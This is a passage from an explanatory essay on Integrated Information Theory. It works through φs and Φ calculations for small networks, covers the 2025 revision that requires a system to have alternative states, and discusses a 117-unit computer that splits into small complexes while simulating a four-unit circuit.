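IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain. Albantakis and colleagues list the properties that they believe no experience could lack, and call them axioms. Suppose someone wakes up in a white room. The experience exists for her, and it is this experience rather than another. She sees the left and right sides of the room together, in a single experience that includes the bed but not the wall behind her head. The experience also has structure, since her body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. For each axiom, they propose a postulate, which is a property that a set of physical parts must have to account for that axiom.

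| Axiom | Postulate | Step in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: there is an experience | The parts affect things and things affect them | Find the transition probability matrix |
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | They affect one another, within the set | Treat everything outside as background |
| Information: it is specific | Their present state picks out one cause state and one effect state | Maximise intrinsic information |
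| Integration: it is one whole | They do this together, not as separate groups | Compare with every partition to get φ<sub>s</sub> |
| Exclusion: it has definite limits | One definite set of parts does it | Keep the overlapping set with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> |
| Composition: it has structure | Subsets have causes and effects of their own, which overlap | Add up distinctions and relations to get Φ |

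Albantakis and colleagues leave space, time, emotion and a sense of self off the list because people can conceive of experiences without them, and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

IIT defines physical existence as cause-effect power, meaning that an experimenter can change a thing by acting on it and can use it to change other things. Mass, charge and chemistry matter only through such effects. IIT therefore does not rule out a conscious electronic brain in principle. What a machine's states represent also does not affect IIT's assessment.

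### The transition probability matrix

The first task is to choose units, such as transistors or neurons. An experimenter must be able to put each unit into a state and read its state afterwards. In the simplest case, each unit has two states, 0 (off) and 1 (on), and all units update together in steps.

The experimenter then sets the state of every unit, waits for one step and reads the result, repeating this until the probability of each result is clear for every possible starting state. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, describe this as finding out that "if we do this", "we see that". Watching the system run isn't enough to distinguish cause from correlation. Two lamps on the same switch go on and off together, but unscrewing one bulb does nothing to the other lamp.

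The results make up the transition probability matrix:

$$p(\bar u \mid u)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\bar u_i \mid \mathrm{do}(u))$$

Here *u* is the state the experimenter imposes, *ū* is a possible next state, and "do" marks the intervention. The product reflects the assumption that each unit responds independently to the previous state.

Take a loop of two units, A and B. At each step A copies the state B was in, B copies the state A was in, and each copies correctly three times out of four. If both are on now, the chance that both are on next is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The whole matrix, with A's state written before B's, is:

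| State now | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 01 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 11 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

Such tables grow quickly. Ten units need about a million entries, and twenty need about a trillion.

The intrinsicality postulate requires that only effects within the candidate set count, so units outside it are treated as background. To calculate effects, one holds the background units in their current state. To calculate causes, one averages over the states they may have been in one step earlier, given the current state of all units. The loop has no units outside it, so we can skip this step.

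### Working out φs for the loop

Suppose the loop is in state 11. The information postulate requires this state to pick out one particular effect, which is the next state with the highest intrinsic information:

$$ii_e(s,\bar s)=p_e(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar s\mid s)}{p_e(\bar s)}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s̄* is a candidate next state, and *p<sub>e</sub>*(*s̄*) is the probability of *s̄* after a random starting state, which is the average of the *s̄* column in the matrix. The logarithm measures how far the current state raises the probability of *s̄* above *p<sub>e</sub>*(*s̄*). The probability in front of the logarithm lowers the score of a system whose current state spreads probability over many next states.

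Every column of the matrix averages 0.25. For the next state 11, the formula gives 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625/0.25), or 0.658. The other three next states have probabilities below 0.25 and so get negative values, which makes 11 the effect state. These values are measured in *ibits*, or intrinsic bits, which are bits weighted by a probability.

There is a matching formula for causes:

$$ii_c(s,\bar s)=p_c(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid\bar s)}{p_c(s)}$$

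The term in front is now the probability that the system came from *s̄*, assuming every previous state was equally likely. The logarithm compares how likely *s̄* was to produce the current state with how likely a random state was to do so. Because the loop is symmetrical, the numbers are the same as before, and the cause state is also 11, with 0.658 ibits.

The integration postulate requires A and B to do this as one system. To test it, one cuts the system into parts and replaces whatever a cut connection carried with random noise. A partition, θ, can cut a part's inputs, its outputs or both. The loss on the effect side is

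$$\varphi_e(s,\theta)=p_e(s'_e\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}$$

where *s′<sub>e</sub>* is the effect state already found and *p<sub>e</sub><sup>θ</sup>* is its probability after the cut. (A negative result counts as zero.) The loss on the cause side, φ<sub>c</sub>, has the same form, and the smaller of the two is the partition's φ<sub>s</sub>.

Two units allow three cuts. If we cut the connection from A to B, B takes the correct state only half the time, and the probability of 11 falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The loss is 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625/0.375) = 0.329. Cutting only the connection from B to A gives the same loss. Cutting both lowers the probability to 0.25 and gives a loss of 0.658.

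The system's φ<sub>s</sub> is its loss under the partition that matters least. Albantakis and colleagues justify this with a principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists. But a partition that cuts more connections tends to cost more, so they divide each loss by the number of connections that the partition could affect before choosing the minimum:

$$\theta'=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\frac{\varphi_s(s,\theta)}{\sum_i |S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|},\qquad \varphi_s(s)=\varphi_s(s,\theta')$$

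|*S*<sup>(i)</sup>| is the number of units in part *i*, and |*X*<sup>(i)</sup>| is the number of units whose inputs to that part the partition cuts. In the loop, the single cuts score 0.329/1 and the double cut scores 0.658/2, so all three tie. When that happens, the rule is to take the partition with the largest loss before division. The loop's φ<sub>s</sub> is therefore 0.658 ibits.

### A pair connected one way

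If A is rewired to copy its own previous state instead of B's, still with 75% reliability, and B copies A as before, the predictions from state 11 don't change. Each unit has a 0.75 chance of being on next, and the probability that both will be on is 0.5625.

The pair still specifies an effect, as the information postulate requires. The average probability of 11 is now 0.3125, because the next state depends only on A, and the intrinsic information is 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625/0.3125), or 0.477. But B sends nothing to A, so the partition that cuts B's output to A leaves the probability of 11 at 0.5625. The loss is 0.5625 × log₂(1) = 0. No partition can produce a smaller loss, so φ<sub>s</sub> is zero.

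The same argument applies to a system of any size. If one group of units affects the rest but the rest cannot affect it, some partition makes no difference to how the units affect each other. Albantakis and colleagues think that a unit belongs to a system only if it and the rest can affect each other, so they made the cuts directional. A purely feedforward network therefore has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero, however intelligently it behaves.

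*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) gives a three-unit version of the comparison. In one network, a ring, each unit copies the one before it. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When copying is 75% reliable and every unit is on, the two networks have the same probabilities for every next state. Yet the ring has a φ<sub>s</sub> of about 0.494 ibits, while the other network, taken as a whole, has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero. Calculating a system's φ<sub>s</sub> therefore requires knowing what it would do from states it isn't in, as well as the probabilities of its next states from its current one.

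### Overlapping sets and the structure inside them

Many sets of units in a brain or a computer will have some integrated information, and most of them overlap. The exclusion postulate allows only one of the overlapping sets to be conscious. One calculates φ<sub>s</sub> for every candidate and keeps the highest:

$$S^*=\underset{S\subseteq U}{\arg\max}\;\varphi_s(s)$$

This set is a *complex*. One then removes its units from the search and looks for the next complex among the remaining units. In principle, the search also covers different grains, from the smallest units to larger ones built out of them.

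In the two-way loop, neither A nor B affects itself, so the pair is the complex. In the one-way pair, A does affect itself, so it forms a complex of one unit with about 0.44 ibits, and B belongs to no complex. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit network with a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.15, which is not a complex because four of its units reach 0.27 by themselves. They suggest that a densely connected region of the brain, mostly at the back of the cortex, may similarly exclude the larger system that contains it.

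φ<sub>s</sub> settles which sets are conscious. How much consciousness a complex has, and what it is like, depend on its internal structure, and here the composition postulate comes in. One examines every subset of the complex to find the cause and the effect that it specifies most irreducibly over units of the complex. A subset with both contributes a *distinction*, provided that they agree with the cause and effect states of the whole. Its value is the smaller of the two:

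$$\varphi_d(m)=\min\{\varphi_c(m),\varphi_e(m)\}$$

In the loop, A alone raises the probability that B will be on next, and B having been on raised the probability that A is on now. The value for both the effect and the cause is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.439. B contributes a matching distinction about A. The two units together contribute no further distinction, because separating A's influence on B from B's influence on A loses nothing.

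Distinctions are *related* if their causes or effects concern the same unit in the same state. The value of a relation is

$$\varphi_r=\min_{d}\; o\,\frac{\varphi_d}{n_d}$$

where *o* is the number of units in the overlap and *n<sub>d</sub>* is the number of different units, counted with their states, in the cause and effect of distinction *d*. A's distinction has a relation with itself, because its cause and its effect both concern B being on, and this is worth another 0.439. The same goes for B's. There is no relation between the two distinctions, as one concerns only B and the other only A. The total is the structured integrated information:

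$$\Phi=\sum\varphi_d+\sum\varphi_r$$

The loop's Φ is 4 × 0.439, or about 1.75 ibits. IIT identifies this small structure with a very slight experience.

Φ depends far more on wiring than on the number of units. Albantakis and colleagues connected six noisy units in a ring and got a φ<sub>s</sub> of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65. When they connected six similar units in a lattice, with each unit combining inputs from several others, they found 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. In theory, six units could have up to 2<sup>63</sup> − 1 relations. Nobody can compute all the distinctions and relations for a cortex or a commercial processor, so claims about these systems have to rest on small examples and general arguments.

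### Three ways to count coins

Albantakis and colleagues describe a small example that bears directly on functionalism, a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight valid coins. The machine inside has three two-state units and so eight possible states, one for each stage of the count. Each coin is an input of 1 and moves the machine to the next state. Without a coin, the machine stays in the same state.

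They designed three such machines, which all produce the same outputs from the same inputs and go through a cycle of eight internal states in the same way. The machines differ in which pattern of 0s and 1s stands for each stage. All three go from 000 to 100 to 010, but their codes differ after that, so they need different connections between the units.

Albantakis and colleagues analysed each machine in state 100. One has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 2 ibits and a Φ of 21.01, with six distinctions. Another has the same φ<sub>s</sub> but fewer distinctions and a Φ of only 3.64. In the remaining machine, unit A affects B and C but they don't affect A. Its φ<sub>s</sub> is zero, and it splits into three tiny complexes. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that systems that do the same things can differ in what they are, and they extend this to digital computers that emulate people.

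This result about the theory is correct, but it isn't an argument against functionalism. A functionalist who thinks the tollbooths have the same mind, or none, will take it as a reason to doubt IIT. The tollbooths also match each other less closely than a brain and its simulation would, because only their overall states correspond, whereas a neuron-by-neuron simulation also matches the states of the parts. A functionalist who requires the parts to correspond can therefore accept that the three tollbooths differ. To challenge that functionalist's view, a defender of IIT needs to show that a machine can match a target part by part and still lack its cause-effect structure.

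### Silent neurons and stored voltages

An inactive unit can still contribute to a system's integrated information. If the two-unit loop is in state 00, each unit's being off makes the other more likely to be off next, and φ<sub>s</sub> is still 0.658. The matrix also describes what would happen if the units were on, which remains true while they are off.

Disabling a unit differs from turning it off. If B is fixed at 0, it cannot be set to 1, so it has no alternative states and drops out of the analysis. That leaves only A, which has no effect on itself, so there is no longer a complex. Albantakis and colleagues show the same contrast in a five-unit network with a Φ of 22.26. Turning one unit off leaves 23 distinctions and lowers Φ somewhat. Disabling the unit shrinks the complex to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35. They draw the surprising conclusion that a working but almost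 inactive cortex could support an experience, such as one of empty space, while a disabled cortex could not.

If silent neurons count because of what they would do, simulated neurons might seem to count too. A programmer can use a debugger to set the stored voltage of neuron 1,000 to −50 millivolts and see the neuron fire. She has manipulated something and observed the result, which seems to meet the requirements for a unit.

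Physically, she has changed the charge in 64 memory cells. IIT's analysis starts from the smallest units that one can manipulate and observe, so the matrix includes the cells but not the voltage. Albantakis and colleagues let a group of small units count as one larger *macro unit* only if the group has a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any set of units within it, because they think one could otherwise "make something out of nothing".

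The 64 cells fail this test. Each holds its own digit and has no direct effect on the other 63, so cutting the group in two makes no difference, and the group's φ<sub>s</sub> is zero. The digits form one number only because of how the program uses them. A macro unit that also included parts of the processor, and spanned the many clock ticks a simulated neuron takes to respond, would have to pass the same test. A functionalist can fairly object that the test presupposes IIT's integration postulate, but it gives the theory a principled reason to analyse the machine rather than the model.

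### The 2025 revision: a system needs alternatives

In the 2023 version, if the two units in the loop always copy correctly, the probability of the effect state is 1 and φ<sub>s</sub> rises from 0.658 to 2 ibits. In October 2025, Mayner and colleagues rejected this treatment of perfect reliability. They consider a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can discover what it does by setting it to 0 and then to 1. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it will stay on for ever. They conclude that it cannot make a difference to itself, because it has no alternatives of its own.

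They therefore require a system to provide its own repertoire of possible states, as well as to specify one of them. They measure the repertoire by *intrinsic differentiation*:

$$i_{\mathrm{diff}}=-\log_2 p(s'\mid s)$$

On the effect side, this is zero if the effect state is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. The cause side has a corresponding quantity. The old intrinsic information gets a new name, *intrinsic specification* (i<sub>spec</sub>), and the smallest of all these values becomes an upper limit on φ<sub>s</sub>:

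$$\varphi_s=\min\{\varphi_c,\varphi_e,ii\},\qquad ii=\min\{i^{c}_{\mathrm{diff}},\,i^{c}_{\mathrm{spec}},\,i^{e}_{\mathrm{diff}},\,i^{e}_{\mathrm{spec}}\}$$

At 75% reliability, the loop's differentiation is −log₂ 0.5625 = 0.830. This is more than 0.658, so its φ<sub>s</sub> stays the same. Tanabe derived a general formula for a ring of *n* units that copy with reliability η:

$$\varphi_s=\min\{2\eta^n\log_2(2\eta),\;-n\log_2\eta\}$$

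The left-hand term is the 2023 value, and the right-hand term is the new limit. For two units they give:

| Reliability of each copy | φ<sub>s</sub>, 2023 version | φ<sub>s</sub>, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| 90% | 1.374 | 0.304 |
| 99% | 1.932 | 0.029 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

An ideal logic gate has only one possible output for given inputs. When calculating the effects of a set of gates, one holds the gates outside it in their current state, so the set's next state is certain. Its differentiation and φ<sub>s</sub> are therefore both zero, whatever its size and whether or not it contains loops. At the grain of its gates, a perfectly deterministic computer contains no complexes, so it lacks even the scattered traces of experience that Tononi and Koch allowed it. Adding a pseudo-random number generator to the program would not change this,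 because the same circuits compute its numbers deterministically.

Earlier results on deterministic examples change too, although Mayner and colleagues do not reanalyse them. The three coin counters are deterministic, so they should all now have a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero, as should the tiny complexes in the one-way machine. The contrast between them disappears unless someone repeats the analysis with noisy units. φ<sub>s</sub> can also fall sharply in noisy examples. The units in the six-unit ring copy correctly about 98.2% of the time, and Tanabe's formula reduces the ring's φ<sub>s</sub> from about 1.74 to 0.16. Mayner and colleagues did reanalyse the six-unit lattice, and found that all six units still form a complex at the original noise level, though differentiation now limits its φ<sub>s</sub>.

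The revision doesn't settle the question of simulation, because real transistors are not ideal gates. If each unit goes wrong once in a billion steps, its differentiation is about 1.4 billionths of an ibit, but differentiation adds up over units that err independently. For a ring of some 700 million such units, the chance of a step without any error is about a half, and φ<sub>s</sub> comes to about 1 ibit, the most that Tanabe's formula allows for a very large ring. A processor isn't a ring, and whether so many of its parts form an irreducible whole is a separate question, but the revision alone doesn't rule out that they do. Mayner and colleagues also note that larger units can be less predictable than the small ones that compose them, because one large-scale state covers many small-scale ones and the background can change during a long time step.

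The revision also gives noise a role that functionalists will find hard to believe. It implies that two perfect copiers have no experience, but that they have a little if they make occasional mistakes. The 2023 article counted in the cortex's favour that neurons seem to interact almost deterministically under well-controlled conditions. Mayner and colleagues now stress that the brain balances order and randomness. These descriptions are compatible, since a thousand units that are each 99.9% reliable are jointly quite unpredictable, but the emphasis has changed considerably in two years.

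### Do the postulates follow from the axioms?

A critic can accept every axiom and reject the postulates. Even if every experience is unified, it doesn't follow that its physical basis must be irreducible, just as an experience of red doesn't require red neurons. A workspace theorist can explain unity by a single representation in the workspace, which a program could also have. The step from axiom to postulate is even larger for exclusion. The fact that an experience includes some things and not others is no obvious reason to consider four units with a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.27 conscious but not the six units around them with 0.15.

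Albantakis and colleagues call the step to the postulates an "inference to a good explanation" rather than a logical deduction. It should be judged by how much it explains, how simply and consistently it does so, and whether its predictions come true. They also rely on IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. If that is right, the structure must have the properties of the experience.

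This is a fair defence of the method, but it means the axioms give the postulates much less certainty than the word "axiom" suggests. The critic disputes the identity itself, so support for it has to come from the theory's explanations. Some of these are good. The cerebellum, for instance, consists of many separate modules, and IIT uses this to explain why its huge number of neurons would add so little to consciousness. But a theory about the brain's computations could explain this by the same modules.

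The axioms are open to a similar worry. Albantakis and colleagues argue that nobody can conceive of an experience that isn't unified, because anyone who tries ends up conceiving of two experiences, each unified. This makes the axiom of integration very hard to deny, but it also makes the axiom look like a rule for counting experiences. It is hard to see how we could use such a rule to decide what to do with a transition probability matrix.

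They also argue that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness because experience has no other essential properties. This argument assumes that a physical basis of consciousness needs only the properties that correspond to essential features of experience. Someone like Seth can agree that no experience has to feel bodily and still think that only living things have experiences.

IIT's formulas have changed while its axioms have not, and not only in the 2025 revision. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 article, gave the five-unit network a Φ of 10.79 and reported that turning one unit off raised it. In the published article, the value is 22.26 and turning the unit off lowers it. Albantakis and colleagues call the theory a work in progress, and refining measures is normal in science, but the changes mean that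 some of IIT's results for computers deserve more trust than others. One-way systems have a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero in both the 2023 and 2025 versions, whereas the amount of consciousness IIT assigns to a system with loops can depend heavily on which version of the formula is used.

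## A worked case: a 117-unit computer simulating a four-unit circuit

The three coin counters went through the same overall states, but their parts didn't correspond to one another. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues designed a small computer whose parts correspond more closely to those of the circuit it simulates. The circuit has four units, and the computer stores the state of each one in a separate place. They applied IIT's analysis to both the circuit and the computer. The calculation bears on a conjecture that Tononi and Koch, who co-wrote the paper, had made ten years earlier, that a computer would break up into many tiny systems.

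Until then, defenders of IIT had mostly relied on a simpler comparison. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example from Tononi and Koch, in which a small system with some Φ has the same function as a feedforward system with more parts and no Φ. The example has little bearing on computers, which aren't feedforward because they write results to memory and read them back. As late as 2021, *What we are is more than what we do* claimed only that a computer "would likely" break down into many parts, whatever software it ran, and testing that claim required analysing a machine with loops.

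### The two targets

The first target has four units, P, Q, R and S. Each is on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from the current states of the units connected to it. PQRS therefore has 16 possible states, and a 16-row table listing the state that follows each one fully describes its behavior.

The second target, WXYZ, has a different internal organization. It implements Rule 110, a well-known cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all update together and all follow the same rule about themselves and their neighbours. The rule is short enough to follow by hand:

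| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell's next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Put differently, a cell that is off copies its right-hand neighbour, and a cell that is on stays on unless both its neighbours are on. (The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110.)

Suppose the four cells form a ring, so that Z is W's left-hand neighbour, and the present state is 0111. W is off and copies X, so it turns on. Y has both neighbours on, so it turns off. X and Z stay on. The next state is therefore 1101. The same rule then returns the ring to 0111, so the ring alternates between these two states for ever.

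### Inside the computer

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe the computer in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. It has 117 on-off units, and its design resembles that of a von Neumann computer, the standard kind, which stores its program in memory and can run a different one if someone changes the memory's contents.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
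| Data registers | Hold the state of the simulation, with one register for each unit of the target |
| Program and instruction registers | Hold the target's transition probability matrix |
| Multiplexer | Combines the state with the matrix to work out the next state |
| Buffers | Hold the next state until the data registers can take it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | Determine when the data registers change |

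When the computer simulates PQRS, the data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ hold the states of P, Q, R and S. The matrix that records what follows each of the 16 states needs only 64 binary digits, four per state, because each unit of the target always responds in the same way to the same inputs. A programmer can simulate a different four-unit circuit by changing these digits, without changing the wiring.

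When the computer simulates one transition of the ring of cells, the data registers W′, X′, Y′ and Z′ start with 0111. These digits go to the multiplexer, a switch that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. It uses the simulated state, 0111, to select 1101 from the stored matrix and sends this to the buffers, while the data registers still hold 0111. The clock then lets the data registers copy the buffers, which completes one step of the simulated ring.

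The buffers store the new values so that the computer can finish calculating from the old state before it changes any of the registers. If W′ turned on as soon as its new value was ready, while the computer was still working out what Z should do, Z would seem to have both neighbours on and would turn off. The computer would then wrongly arrive at 1100.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one update of the target. Its units all update together, each responding to the state of its inputs one update earlier, so a signal takes several updates to pass through a chain of several units. The frequency dividers slow the clock's signal to allow for this delay. They halve its frequency three times, so a signal that came at every update comes at every eighth.

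An observer who read the four data registers only once every eight updates would see exactly the target's sequence of states. If she set the registers to some other state at the start of a cycle, the computer would continue as the target would from that state, because the matrix has an entry for it. So this computer meets the requirement that the coin counters failed, because each unit of the target has its own counterpart in the machine and the counterparts go through the right states in the right order.

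### One complex and twenty-four

According to Marshall and colleagues, all four units of PQRS together form a single complex, with a Φ that is high for a system of its size and a cause-effect structure of many distinctions and relations. Four units have 15 subsets that could each contribute a distinction, and 15 distinctions could have up to 32,767 relations.

The computer as a whole has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero. It breaks up into 24 complexes, each with few distinctions, few relations and a Φ of at most 6. The complexes don't overlap, so on average they contain fewer than five of the 117 units. Even the highest Φ is only slightly above the 4 ibits that the 2023 formulas would give the loop between A and B if the two units copied each other without error. Marshall and colleagues report that the result is robust across the system's states.

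Nobody could have computed these numbers by checking every case. The full matrix for 117 on-off units would have 2<sup>117</sup> rows, a number with 36 digits, and there are about as many candidate sets to compare. Marshall and colleagues explain that the computer has bottlenecks, narrow central pathways that carry much of its activity, and that these allow shortcuts in the calculation. The calculation might not have been feasible for a less orderly machine of the same size.

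Under IIT, the computer's φ<sub>s</sub> of zero as a whole matters less than its lack of any large complex, in particular one resembling the complex formed by PQRS. By the same rule, a person's nervous system would have almost no φ<sub>s</sub> as a whole, because the optic nerve carries signals almost entirely from the eye to the brain. The person can still be conscious under IIT because part of the nervous system can form a complex.

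### How the wiring causes the split

The whole computer has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero because of its clock. The clock has to tick at the same rate whatever the computer is calculating, so it affects the data registers but they don't affect it, as in the one-way pair. φ<sub>s</sub> is also zero for any smaller set that includes part of the clock and part of the circuitry it controls.

Similarly, the program affects what the multiplexer passes on, but the results must not change the program, or the computer would soon be simulating a different circuit.

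The remaining loop carries the simulation, running from the data registers through the multiplexer to the buffers and back. It is usually open, although a functionalist might see influence returning to the data registers and expect a complex at least as large as PQRS. For most of the eight updates, the clock keeps the buffers from changing the data registers. When IIT calculates the effects of a set of units, it holds everything outside the set, here including the clock, in its current state. So while the clock is blocking the way, the buffers can't affect the data registers at the next update.

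Consider only the four data registers at such a moment, and assume that each keeps its digit by copying itself. They hold 0111 and are certain to hold 0111 at the next update. This is still certain if we cut every connection that might run from one register to another. The loss is 1 × log₂(1/1) = 0, so the four registers do not form a complex.

In the four-unit ring, turning X off in the state 0111 makes the next state 0111 instead of 1101, so the change to X alters both its neighbours, W and Y, in a single update. In the computer, turning off X′, the unit that stands for X, doesn't change W′ or Y′ at the next update. It changes some units in the multiplexer, then others further along, and W′ and Y′ change only when the clock signal allows them to update. The computer does reproduce X's effect on its neighbours after this delay, but IIT considers the direct effects of units on one another,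 and X′ has no direct effect on W′ or Y′.

The clock does open the loop to the buffers once per cycle, and the argument from the blocked connection doesn't apply at that update. Marshall and colleagues explain the result more generally by pointing out that the computer is modular and has bottlenecks. One simulated unit can influence another only through shared machinery. Because φ<sub>s</sub> depends on the partition that makes the least difference, a narrow connection between two groups of units limits how integrated they can be together, however active each group is. Smaller groups on either side can then have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than the larger set, and under the exclusion postulate the units belong to those smaller groups.

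These features aren't signs of a bad design. A computer can simulate any four-unit circuit with the same wiring only because the connections between the simulated units are digits in a table, which a shared multiplexer reads. If an engineer gave X′ its own wires to W′ and Y′, the simulation could do without the table, but the machine would then be a copy of one circuit and couldn't run anything else. (It might also be conscious to the same slight degree as the circuit, as far as IIT is concerned.)

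### What happens when the program changes

Findlay and colleagues also analysed the computer while it simulated WXYZ. The two target circuits have substantially different cause-effect structures because their units affect one another in different ways. The computer's structures stay simple and stereotyped whichever circuit it simulates.

Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation between function and cause-effect structure. The term comes from the study of brain damage, where it means that either of two abilities can be lost without the other. Here, PQRS and the computer simulating it have the same function but different structures, while the computer simulating PQRS and the computer simulating WXYZ have different functions but nearly the same structure.

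The second result doesn't follow from the fixed wiring alone, because a system's cause-effect structure also depends on its current state. The program is physically part of that state, as a pattern of ons and offs in the program registers. A different program could therefore have given the computer a very different structure. The calculation shows that it doesn't, at least for these two programs.

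A defender of IIT can take this result to show that the computer's function belongs to our description of the computer and tells us nothing about what the computer is. A functionalist can accept every number and reply that an analysis that gives nearly the same answer whatever the machine is computing would, by extension, hardly distinguish a simulated brain from payroll software, which suggests that it measures the wrong thing. Both sides accept the calculation, so it can't settle which of them is right. It does rule out a compromise on which IIT is true but a simulation that is faithful enough, down to the state of each unit, automatically has the right cause-effect structure.

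Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, conclude more broadly that intelligence and consciousness can each occur without the other. Their evidence for consciousness without intelligence comes from people. Dreamers can have vivid experiences while unable to reflect or remember, and some meditators report an intense awareness with no thoughts, objects or sense of self. The question for computers is whether intelligence can occur without consciousness, and for this they rely on the analysis by Findlay and colleagues. A functionalist can agree with everything Tononi and Boly say about dreams, since a dreaming brain is still computing a great deal.

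### From four units to a brain

Most readers will care about PQRS only for what it suggests about larger systems. Extending the result from a four-unit circuit to a simulated brain relies on argument, and nobody has done the calculations at that scale.

Marshall and colleagues argue that one can extend the computer to any size, to simulate any target as precisely as one likes, and that the features that split it into small complexes will remain. A bigger computer of this design has more registers, a longer program and a larger multiplexer, but the clock still gets no feedback from the data, and the simulated units still affect one another only through shared machinery. On this argument, the number of small complexes may grow with the computer, but they don't merge into a large one.

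The 117-unit computer looks up the target's next state in a table. No computer could simulate the Hill-Tononi model this way, because even if each of its 60,600 neurons were only on or off, the number of rows in the table would have more than 18,000 digits. Hill's program instead calculates each neuron's next voltage. This puts even more of the work through shared circuits than a table does, so the difference seems unlikely to help the functionalist.

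The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, given enough cells and the right starting pattern. Four cells are too few, but a computer that could simulate a long enough row of them could in principle simulate neurons too, though very slowly and indirectly. So there is no class of "brain-like" programs that lies beyond a machine of this kind and might need a different analysis.

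Cook's proof, however, covers only what the machine can compute, not how many complexes a larger machine would have or how high their Φ would be. Conclusions about those depend on the argument about clocks, programs and bottlenecks. That argument is good for larger versions of the same design but weaker for a commercial processor, which differs in more than size and might have dense loops where the 117-unit machine has none.

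In their abstract, Findlay and colleagues write that according to IIT a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience. This is a claim about what is possible, and one good example does much to establish it. Tononi and Boly go further, writing that the result holds for computers of any size, and that IIT's postulates can already be used to prove that present-day computers, even if functionally equivalent to us, would not be equivalent to us in experience. A single 117-unit design can't establish this claim about every such computer without the argument for extending the result.

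If the argument works, a computer simulating the thalamocortical system would contain an enormous number of tiny complexes and no large one. Tononi and Boly expect much the same of a brain in dreamless sleep. They don't think the tiny complexes are conscious in any meaningful sense, and compare them to a temperature of −270 °C, which is above absolute zero but not warm.

The example has other limits besides its size. Its units are idealised, and a real logic gate consists of several transistors, so the "finest grain" in the analysis is finer than anything in the program but still coarser than a chip's transistors. Findlay and colleagues also considered larger units, which might in principle restore the target's structure and need a separate analysis. The results also assume IIT, so they show what the theory implies about a small computer but give someone who rejects it no new reason to believe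 it.

The result for PQRS also conflicts with the 2025 revision of IIT. PQRS and the computer both repeat the same sequence of states indefinitely, so both are deterministic. Under the revision, PQRS should therefore not form a complex, any more than the coin counters do, and the contrast between one rich complex and 24 poor ones disappears. Marshall and colleagues include the new requirement in their summary of IIT but still report the earlier results for PQRS. They propose adding randomness to both the target and the simulator in future work, but with a neuromorphic computer as the simulator. For the 117-unit machine, someone would have to make the units of both circuits slightly unreliable and redo the calculation. The whole computer would still have a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero, because the connections from the clock would still run only one way. It is not known how rich the target's complex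 would be or how many of the 24 small ones would survive.

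## Whether larger units recover the simulated circuit

The 117-unit computer splits into 24 small complexes when one analyses its smallest units, one update at a time. But the units of a conscious system can be large and slow, and under IIT the correct grain is whichever gives the highest φ<sub>s</sub>. Albantakis and colleagues say the candidate units in a brain range from whole regions down to quarks. The computer's four data registers, read once every eight updates, go through exactly the states of PQRS. So someone who accepts every postulate of IIT can still object that the analysis should group each register with the circuitry that updates it, treat each group as one unit that takes eight updates to respond, and look for PQRS there.

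If IIT allowed these groups, they would respond to one another as P, Q, R and S do, and the computer might have a complex much like the target's. The same might then be true of a simulated brain. A defender of IIT would find this objection harder to dismiss than a functionalist's, because it relies on the theory's own rules.

### Two ways to build a larger unit

*Coarse-graining* describes a group of units by how many are on, regardless of which ones. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) showed that a coarse-grained system can have more integrated information than the small units that compose it. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the formulas of IIT 4.0. Four units, A, B, C and D, are all off, and each has a 5% chance of being on at the next step. A's chance rises by 80 percentage points if C and D are both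 on, by 10 if B is on, and by 1 if A itself is on. The other units follow the same pattern, so A and B depend mainly on whether C and D are both on, and vice versa. No set of these small units has a φ<sub>s</sub> above 0.044.

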